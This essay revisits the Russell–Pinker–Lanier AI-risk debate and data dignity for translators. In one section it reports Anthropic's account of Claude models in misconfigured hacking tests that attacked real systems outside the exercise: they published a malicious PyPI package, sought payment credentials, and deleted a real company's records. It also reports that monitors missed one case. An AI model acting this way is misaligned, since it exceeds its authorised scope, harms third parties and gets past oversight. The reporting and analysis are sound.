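The one clear sign of slowing stems from concern about AI's dangers, not from the disappointment with its progress that causes an AI winter. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a digest of AI news, cites an Ars Technica report that Anthropic has delayed training its next model because of concerns about safety and about AI improving itself.

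### Break-ins without malice

Russell had argued that a machine can do harm without ill will if its objective leaves something out. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents that resemble what he described, in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' computers during tests of the models' hacking ability.

Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model had to break into a target machine in a fictional scenario and retrieve secret information, called the flag. According to the prompts, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but somebody had misconfigured the environment and left the connection open. The prompts did not specify which systems were in scope, and the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic builds into its products. Single runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

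The worst case involved a model called Claude Mythos 5. It set out to plant a malicious package in PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. It needed a PyPI account, which required an email address, which in turn required a phone number. It tried to use credentials for online payment services and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for the number. When that failed, it found a free disposable email service, opened the PyPI account and published three versions of the package. Fifteen systems installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to get into a real security company's database.

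Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In its written reasoning, it acknowledged that the company was real but treated it as part of the exercise. An internal research model tested at length whether the internet it had reached was real, wrongly concluded that the network was a complete replica, and broke into outsiders' accounts. It stopped when it recognised the mistake, although it usually carried on when Anthropic reran the episode. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked outside systems after failing to abort its task.

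When Anthropic first reported three of the incidents in July, it considered them closer to operational failures because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It later changed its mind. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the record and edited the evidence to make the setting look more real. The model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but continued the attack, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness in pursuit of the task and to biased reasoning, in which the models read the evidence in whatever way allowed them to continue. It found no attempt by the models to hide their actions, no coordination with other systems and no goal beyond the exercise.

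This fits Russell's account of the mechanism well. The objective was to get the flag, and the interests of strangers on the internet were a variable it left out. Mythos 5 looked for money without being told to, because money would buy a phone number, which is a small example of an instrumental goal.

Pinker was right that such a system doesn't have to want to dominate anyone. But in the 2020 conversation he also rejected the idea that it could cause harm as a side effect. He called the scenarios self-refuting because they require designers foolish enough to give an untested system a single goal and great power, and a supposedly intelligent system foolish enough to ignore everything else. He thought the mistake too "moronic" for engineers to need a warning. The designers in this case had made a more ordinary mistake with a network setting, and the system that behaved recklessly was among the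 most capable in the world.

They were also following Pinker's recommendation to test the system before giving it control over anything. Russell had replied in 2020 that testing would never give much confidence, because one would have to simulate the whole world and every way a system might use it. He mentioned Intel's Pentium chip, which was tested extensively and still got some arithmetic wrong. Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. Its later tests are also hard to interpret, because the models take harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings are simulated, which is true in those tests.

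The incidents are much weaker evidence for catastrophe. The models had been told to break into a computer, although they attacked the wrong targets. Opus 4.7 went ahead far less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Most importantly, Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight, and a machine that people can still stop and retrain is not the one Russell feared most. Nothing in the four cases contradicts what Pinker told Russell, that a machine need not protect itself merely because it has a goal. Pinker's example was his own iPhone, which does nothing to stop him dropping it into a toilet.

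However, a set of new monitoring programs missed the Mythos 5 case when Anthropic tested them on the records of the incidents. The programs, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness, missed it because they relied on the model's statements that nothing was real. A system can apparently escape detection without trying to if its mistaken account of events is convincing enough.

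### The internet connection as an actuator

Lanier placed the danger in actuators, but none of these break-ins required a drone, a 3-D printer or a robot arm. An ordinary internet connection did the same job. If that connection counts as an actuator, his advice to control actuators did well. Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

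But that remedy has limits. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case that the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported in August. Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet after the testers deliberately gave it access. An agent that books travel or maintains software needs a connection, so society cannot ban connections as it might ban killer drones.

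Lanier also claimed that the algorithm behind the actuator would be "of little importance". Anthropic's follow-up work is hard to reconcile with this claim. Its researchers built a simulated copy of the capture-the-flag task and ran different models in it. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, about 30%. The task was the same, so the difference came from the models. Anthropic is unsure how well the simulation predicts behaviour elsewhere.

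His own example has held up better. Both armies in Ukraine have used cheap armed drones in great numbers, mostly with human pilots, and the absence of AI does not lessen the harm to victims. Similarly, companies that make DNA to order can compare orders with known dangerous sequences and refuse any that match, whether the design came from a terrorist or a program.

Even there, the algorithm changes what the controls must catch. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Horvitz and colleagues (2025) used AI to rewrite the sequences of known toxins while trying to preserve their function. Screening software missed many of the rewritten versions until its developers improved it. Controlling the device was still the right policy, but the people running the controls had to update them as the programs changed.

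### How the participants changed their views

In 2020 Pinker and Russell agreed more than their argument suggested. Russell said he did not find it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity. He expected early warnings, after which people would either restrict development or learn to make the systems provably safe. They disagreed about how to avoid that outcome. Pinker thought the catastrophe stories wasted talent that should go to climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Russell thought engineers could not prevent a failure if nobody was willing to describe it.

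Pinker also objected that the stories always give the machine a single goal. Russell answered that any list of goals amounts to one ranking of possible futures, and that people will always leave something off the list. His example was the colour of the sky. Nobody lists it among human values, because nobody is proposing to change it, but many people would be upset if a machine turned it orange with pink stripes. He therefore wanted to abandon fixed objectives and build machines that are uncertain about what people want. He admitted that such a machine might change people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy.

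Russell has become more willing to support restrictions since 2014, when he thought government limits on basic research would be misdirected. In October 2025 he signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. The two positions are compatible, because the statement concerns superintelligence and not research in general, but the second is much more urgent.

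Pinker conceded to Aaronson in 2022 that large neural networks had refuted his intuitions about what they could do, but he did not change his mind about the danger. He argued that intelligence is a set of mechanisms for particular goals, not a substance that a machine can have more and more of, so the future would bring no superintelligence, "just better and better gadgets". Aaronson answered with an imaginary copy of Einstein's brain that runs a thousand times faster. He thought most people would call that superintelligent, whatever the correct definition of intelligence, and that whether anyone can build it is an engineering question. Pinker's description of AI systems as gadgets has become harder to defend now that models from one family prove theorems, write software and break into computers.

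Lanier's position has changed least. In a Guardian interview of March 2023, he said the danger was not that AI would destroy people but that it would drive them insane. He thought people could die out that way if technology left them unable to understand one another or act in their own interest. In the podcast interview *Jaron Lanier*, Szeps introduces him as a leader of the dissidents who think the industry exaggerates both what AI can do and how dangerous it is. The claim that the industry exaggerates what AI can do has become much harder to defend since 2014.

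### Bottlenecks and resilience

A doubter can now accept rapid progress in AI and still reject the idea that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle, as Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan do. Two of them presented an earlier version of this view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which compared AI to electricity and the internet. The three expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will set the pace of that transformation. For example, AI may find new drugs faster while clinical trials still take years. They criticise people who end the discussion there, and want to know how trials could become faster too.

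They regard alignment as one defence among many and say the most neglected is resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If so, making a few companies' models safe will not be enough. This position keeps most of what was sensible in Lanier's advice about actuators and does not depend on the belief that AI is a myth.

Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between tasks where a computer or a simple test can verify success, such as the Riemann proof, and open-ended tasks where it cannot. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended research and write papers about it, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the results. Their main dispute with the AI Futures Project is over which kind of task matters most in AI research. Progress may soon accelerate sharply if the research consists mostly of work that a machine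 can check, but people will hold it back for longer if it depends on judging which questions are worth asking. METR's estimate is compatible with either possibility, because AI can speed up a laboratory considerably while its staff still choose the questions.

The position is less reassuring about harm than about the pace of change, because organisational delay does little to slow an attacker. A hospital has to approve and adopt a new drug before patients benefit, but Mythos 5 got its package onto fifteen computers without any of their owners deciding to adopt AI. Kapoor and colleagues can reply that this is why they want more resilience, but building resilience also requires people and organisations to change, which by their own account happens slowly.

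## Whether AI still depends on unpaid human work

In 2014 Lanier argued that translators were "still needed" even as their pay fell, because machine translation services depended on a daily supply of new human translations. He has since turned the complaint into a proposal called data dignity, under which people would get credit and payment when their data contributes to an AI system's output.

Lanier had already raised similar ideas in a talk at Harvard, which the Shorenstein Center's *The Digital Economy Since Who Owns The Future?* (2015) summarises. He said that if society treats people as obsolete while still using their work, the economy shrinks "on paper", because nobody counts the value of that work. He said society should either find a way to price information or admit that it had given up on markets, and then consider something like a basic income. He now likes the idea of a basic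 income less. In the Foresight Institute's *The AI future where humans get paid to be creative*, a podcast of May 2026, he argues that it would be unstable and that paying people for contributions to AI could share the benefits better.

### How data dignity would work

Researchers first called the idea "data as labour". In *Will AI kill our creativity or enhance it?* (2025), an episode of the neuroscientist David Eagleman's podcast Inner Cosmos, Lanier credits the present name to Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft. *A Blueprint for a Better Digital Society*, a 2018 Harvard Business Review article by Lanier and the economist Glen Weyl, describes a market in which services would pay people for their data and people would pay for services that use other people's data.

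The first step is to trace an output to its sources. Lanier's essay "There Is No A.I.", published in The New Yorker in April 2023, treats a large model as a collaboration among the people who supplied its data. According to UCTV's *Data Dignity and the Inversion of AI* (2023), a recorded talk on the essay, a "provenance calculation mechanism" would work out how much each input influenced a result. Someone who asked for a Christmas card would also get a list of its top twelve sources, and could ask the program to replace one of them. Lanier also wants the list for safety. If someone disguised a request for bomb-making instructions as one for a cake recipe, the list would reveal a bomb-making document among the sources.

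The most direct way to measure a document's influence is to retrain the model without it and see how the answer changes. Doing this for every document is impractical, so researchers estimate the effect instead. Grosse, Bae and colleagues at Anthropic did so in 2023 for models with up to 52 billion parameters. They found that influence on a typical output was spread over a great many training passages rather than concentrated in a handful. A list of twelve might therefore leave out most of what went into the card. Tracing influence is much easier when a chatbot looks up web pages while answering, since it can record which ones it used. In that case, Lanier's example of a reporter who gets paid when a bot relies on her reporting is realistic (quoted in Nielsen 2023, *Jaron Lanier Interview With The Guardian*).

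If someone asks an AI for a cat playing a banjo, Lanier says, almost any of the Internet's many cat pictures could have served as a source. He therefore wants to measure both a contribution's influence and its fungibility, meaning how easily other people's work could have replaced it.

Paying translators only for what each one adds could leave them with nothing. Suppose a service earns $100 million a year from the examples of a million translators, and would work equally well without any one of them. Each translator would then be paid nothing, even though the service depends on their combined work. A translator also couldn't get a better price by threatening to withdraw her work. A body representing all million could, and if it won half the revenue, each member would receive $50 a year.

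Lanier and Weyl call such a body a mediator of individual data. *The Bold Idea Behind Data Dignity*, a 2019 account by the consultancy Xische, describes it as larger than an individual and smaller than a nation, rather like a union. It would handle requests for its members' data and collect the payments. Members could still choose a free service over money, as long as they could see what data a company had collected and how the company used it. In 2015 Lanier expected users to accept paying for such services once they earned something from the same economy.

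Eagleman raised a more philosophical objection. If a poem owes most to a certain John Smith, Smith owes his style to the whole culture around him, so why should he get the money? Lanier replied that people must be the beneficiaries of technology, and that we have to treat them as sources partly on faith, with "rough justice" as the result. A less mystical answer is that copyright already pays poets without working out what they owe to earlier poets, and a payment scheme can do the same.

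### Fewer jobs for translators

Economists have since measured part of the decline that Lanier described. Llanos-Paredes and Frey of Oxford compared 695 local labour markets in the United States after Google Translate became a phone app in 2010. Translator employment did worse where more people took up the app. Places that use the app heavily may differ in other ways, so the researchers also used an instrumental variable, a factor that should affect translators' jobs only through use of the app. The result held up in that analysis and in placebo tests, which looked for the same effect where the app could not have caused it.

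Lanier was right about the direction of machine translation's effect on translators, but somewhat early about the job losses. In an account for Convoco, the researchers estimate that about 28,000 more translator jobs would have been created between 2010 and 2023 without machine translation. The Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* reports that Google Translate at first only slowed the profession's growth, but that the number of American translators has dropped markedly in the past five years. Their share of all employment is almost 20% below its peak, and their pay has slipped relative to other workers'.

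Freelancers show the effect of chatbots more directly. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes research that compared online work before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. After the release, translators completed fewer tasks and earned less on average, while web developers completed more and earned more. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) summarises a study by Teutloff and colleagues, which found that demand for freelance writing and translation fell most for short jobs.

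The figures from China are less discouraging. Fan Wenyang's *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？* ("Is AI taking translators' livelihoods?", 2026) reports a speech by Peng Tianyang, who heads a translation school in Beijing. The industry's output fell in 2025, but the official figures leave out technology companies that sell AI translation. About 6.87 million people worked in translation, and the number was growing by 0.9% a year. Companies used machine translation alone for nearly 30% of their translation tasks and had a person correct a machine's draft for about 40%. Peng said that no reputable publisher would print an unedited machine translation.

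These employment statistics cannot settle Lanier's argument, because translators would lose work whether the programs still depended on their unacknowledged work or no longer needed it. His buggy-whip comparison depends on which of these is happening.

### What the models still need from people

The translation programs of 2014 learned from texts paired with human translations, while a modern language model learns mostly from ordinary text in many languages. *Translators as Invisible Teachers of AI* (2026) is sympathetic to translators but accepts that it would be wrong to say such models were "born of translation data alone". It still calls that data foundational.

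In 2023, Briakou, Cherry and Foster at Google found more than 30 million translated pairs, in at least 44 languages, scattered through the training text of the company's PaLM model. When they trained smaller models without such material, the models translated less well, but the effect was smaller in larger models. Translators had contributed without knowing it, as Lanier said, but the models were becoming less dependent on them.

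Lanier's point about slang also applies differently now. A model still needs human writing to keep up with a changing language, but it can learn a new expression from anyone who uses it, without waiting for a translator to translate it. Translators still have a special role because, when they correct a machine's draft, they pair a mistake with its correction, which is excellent training material. *Translators as Invisible Teachers of AI* describes translators' suspicion that these corrections end up training the systems that undercut them. Clients pay for the correction, but usually not for any later use of it.

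AI companies pay some people directly for training data. Mercor, a firm that recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to write and grade answers for AI companies, said in October 2025 that it was paying them more than $1.5 million a day. An OpenAI contractor paid workers in Kenya less than $2 an hour to label violent and abusive text. So "unpaid" no longer describes all the human work behind AI. But even the well-paid experts have no claim on later revenue from the model, so in Lanier's terms their pay is still closer to an informal benefit than to a formal one.

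Other training methods need few new human examples. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described a model called R1-Zero, which practised on mathematics and programming problems while a program checked its answers. At this stage people supplied no worked solutions, and the model's score on a hard mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 71%. The method still relied on earlier human work, because DeepSeek had first trained the underlying model on trillions of words and word fragments, most of them ultimately from people.

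Companies also train models on text written by other models. But Shumailov and colleagues showed in Nature in 2024 that models trained repeatedly on their predecessors' output get worse, losing rare material first. Other researchers found that keeping the original human text in the training data largely prevents this decline, so human text still matters, but it can be old.

The claim that translators are "still needed" holds for work they have already done, but much less for work they might do in the future. This weakens Lanier's contrast between translators and whip makers, but there is still a case for paying translators. His argument now supports royalties better than wages, since a songwriter collects royalties on an old song even if nobody wants a new one from her.

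Lanier rejects the premise that AI companies have all the data they need. In Beauty at Work's *The Promise and Peril of AI*, a podcast released on 31 December 2025, he said this assumes that people will stop being creative, and he expects them to invent new kinds of valuable data. He is probably right about data on people themselves, such as what they find funny or want from a nurse, because a computer cannot check those answers independently, as it often can in mathematics and programming. People will surely go on creating things, but AI companies may not have to buy them.

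### What companies have paid, and to whom

Large owners of text have sold it. News Corp licensed its newspapers to OpenAI in 2024 in a deal that its own Wall Street Journal valued at more than $250 million over five years. Reddit, whose users write its discussions without pay, reportedly gets about $60 million a year from Google. HarperCollins offered some authors $2,500 a book for a three-year AI licence. The money went to those who could withhold a large collection, as the example of the million translators would suggest. Reddit's users had no mediator and got no share. Lanier complained in a 2023 interview with UnHerd that music streaming had raised up the platform and demoted the musician, and Reddit's deal follows the same pattern.

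The largest payment to authors came from a lawsuit that Anthropic agreed to settle in September 2025 for $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 for each of about 480,000 books before legal fees. Federal judge William Alsup gave the settlement preliminary approval that month. It compensates authors for piracy, not for training. Alsup had ruled in June that training a model on books was fair use, which requires no permission, but that Anthropic had no right to build a permanent library from pirated copies. Under his ruling, a company that buys a used copy and scans it owes the author nothing. Two days after that ruling, another judge in the same district ruled for Meta but warned that training without permission would often be illegal because the models' output could flood the market for the originals.

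Anthropic's revenue gives a rough idea of how much a proper scheme could pay. It was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (Fortune, November 2026). A tenth of that, $1.7 billion, would come to $1.70 each if shared equally among a billion contributors, which would make no difference to anyone's financial security. Shared among a million, it would come to $1,700 each. That much from one company in one quarter would matter to a translator, but the scheme could pay it only by leaving out 999 of every 1,000 contributors. The tenth is arbitrary, and other AI companies would presumably pay too. But Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, which such a payment would have quadrupled, so customers would probably have to bear much of the cost.

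Lanier conceded on Inner Cosmos that someone whose picture of a shoe helped make another picture might get "quite a bit less" than a nickel. He is more interested in kinds of work that do not exist yet. He imagines people using AI-run printers to extend their bodies so they can fly about in space, and expects the best contributors of data for this to get rich. Eagleman added that paying little for the millionth cat picture would push people to make something new.

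Paying more for rare and original data may be a good way to encourage invention, but it is a poor answer to the translators' problem. In 2015 Lanier objected that income from online video follows a Zipf distribution, in which the second-highest earner gets half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on. If payments for data followed the same distribution and the $1.7 billion were split among a million people, the top contributor would get about $118 million and the median contributor about $236. Lanier wants formal benefits that support a middle class, and he told Eagleman that creativity must not become the measure of human worth. Under this scheme most people would need another source of income, and he has given up on the obvious one.

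### "Made of human abilities"

In the Guardian interview that Nielsen quotes, Lanier called the idea of AI surpassing human ability "silly because it's made of human abilities". He said a car can go faster than a runner, yet nobody says it has become a better runner.

Lanier's argument is sound as a point about credit. Boran (2026), in *There is no AI, just a vast human collaboration*, reports Lanier's more recent version, that data "doesn't come from angels" but from people and their work. Lanier compares a language model to Wikipedia, except that the model's contributors are less visible and most never volunteered. That is a good reason to name and pay them where possible, however capable the model becomes.

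A model's dependence on human work is not a reason to expect it to stop at human level. Wikipedia contains more than any one of its contributors knows. In USC Annenberg's *Artificial Intelligence gets better when you turn it upside down*, Lanier himself writes that a model "finds hidden correspondences in what people did" and often solves new problems, such as how a parachute would fit on a cat. If the correspondences were hidden, the people who supplied the data had not noticed them, and some may be much more valuable than the one in this example.

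A program that can test its own attempts also doesn't have to stay close to its examples. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go from the rules and from playing against itself, without any human games. It then won 100 games to none against the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Language models start from human text, but testing their attempts can take them beyond it too. In 2023 DeepMind's FunSearch, which paired a language model with a program that scored its output, found better solutions to the cap set problem in mathematics than any previously known. This is evidence against the view that language models only recombine what people already know.

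Lanier told UnHerd that these programs "don't actually represent ideas" and only mash things up to satisfy classifiers. Researchers at Anthropic found evidence against this in 2025. When Claude gave the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, it used some of the same internal components each time for smallness and for opposites. That is hard to describe as pasting together phrases from a corpus, though it doesn't show that Claude understands as a person does.

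Lanier's car comparison does not help him much either. Messengers on foot lost their work to vehicles even though a car is not a better runner, and a translator whose client prefers a chatbot is in the same position, whatever anyone calls the chatbot's ability. In the USC Annenberg essay, Lanier says that seeing AI as a creature and seeing it as a collaboration are equivalent "from a strict technical point of view". If so, choosing to see it as a collaboration cannot limit what the machine will be able to do.
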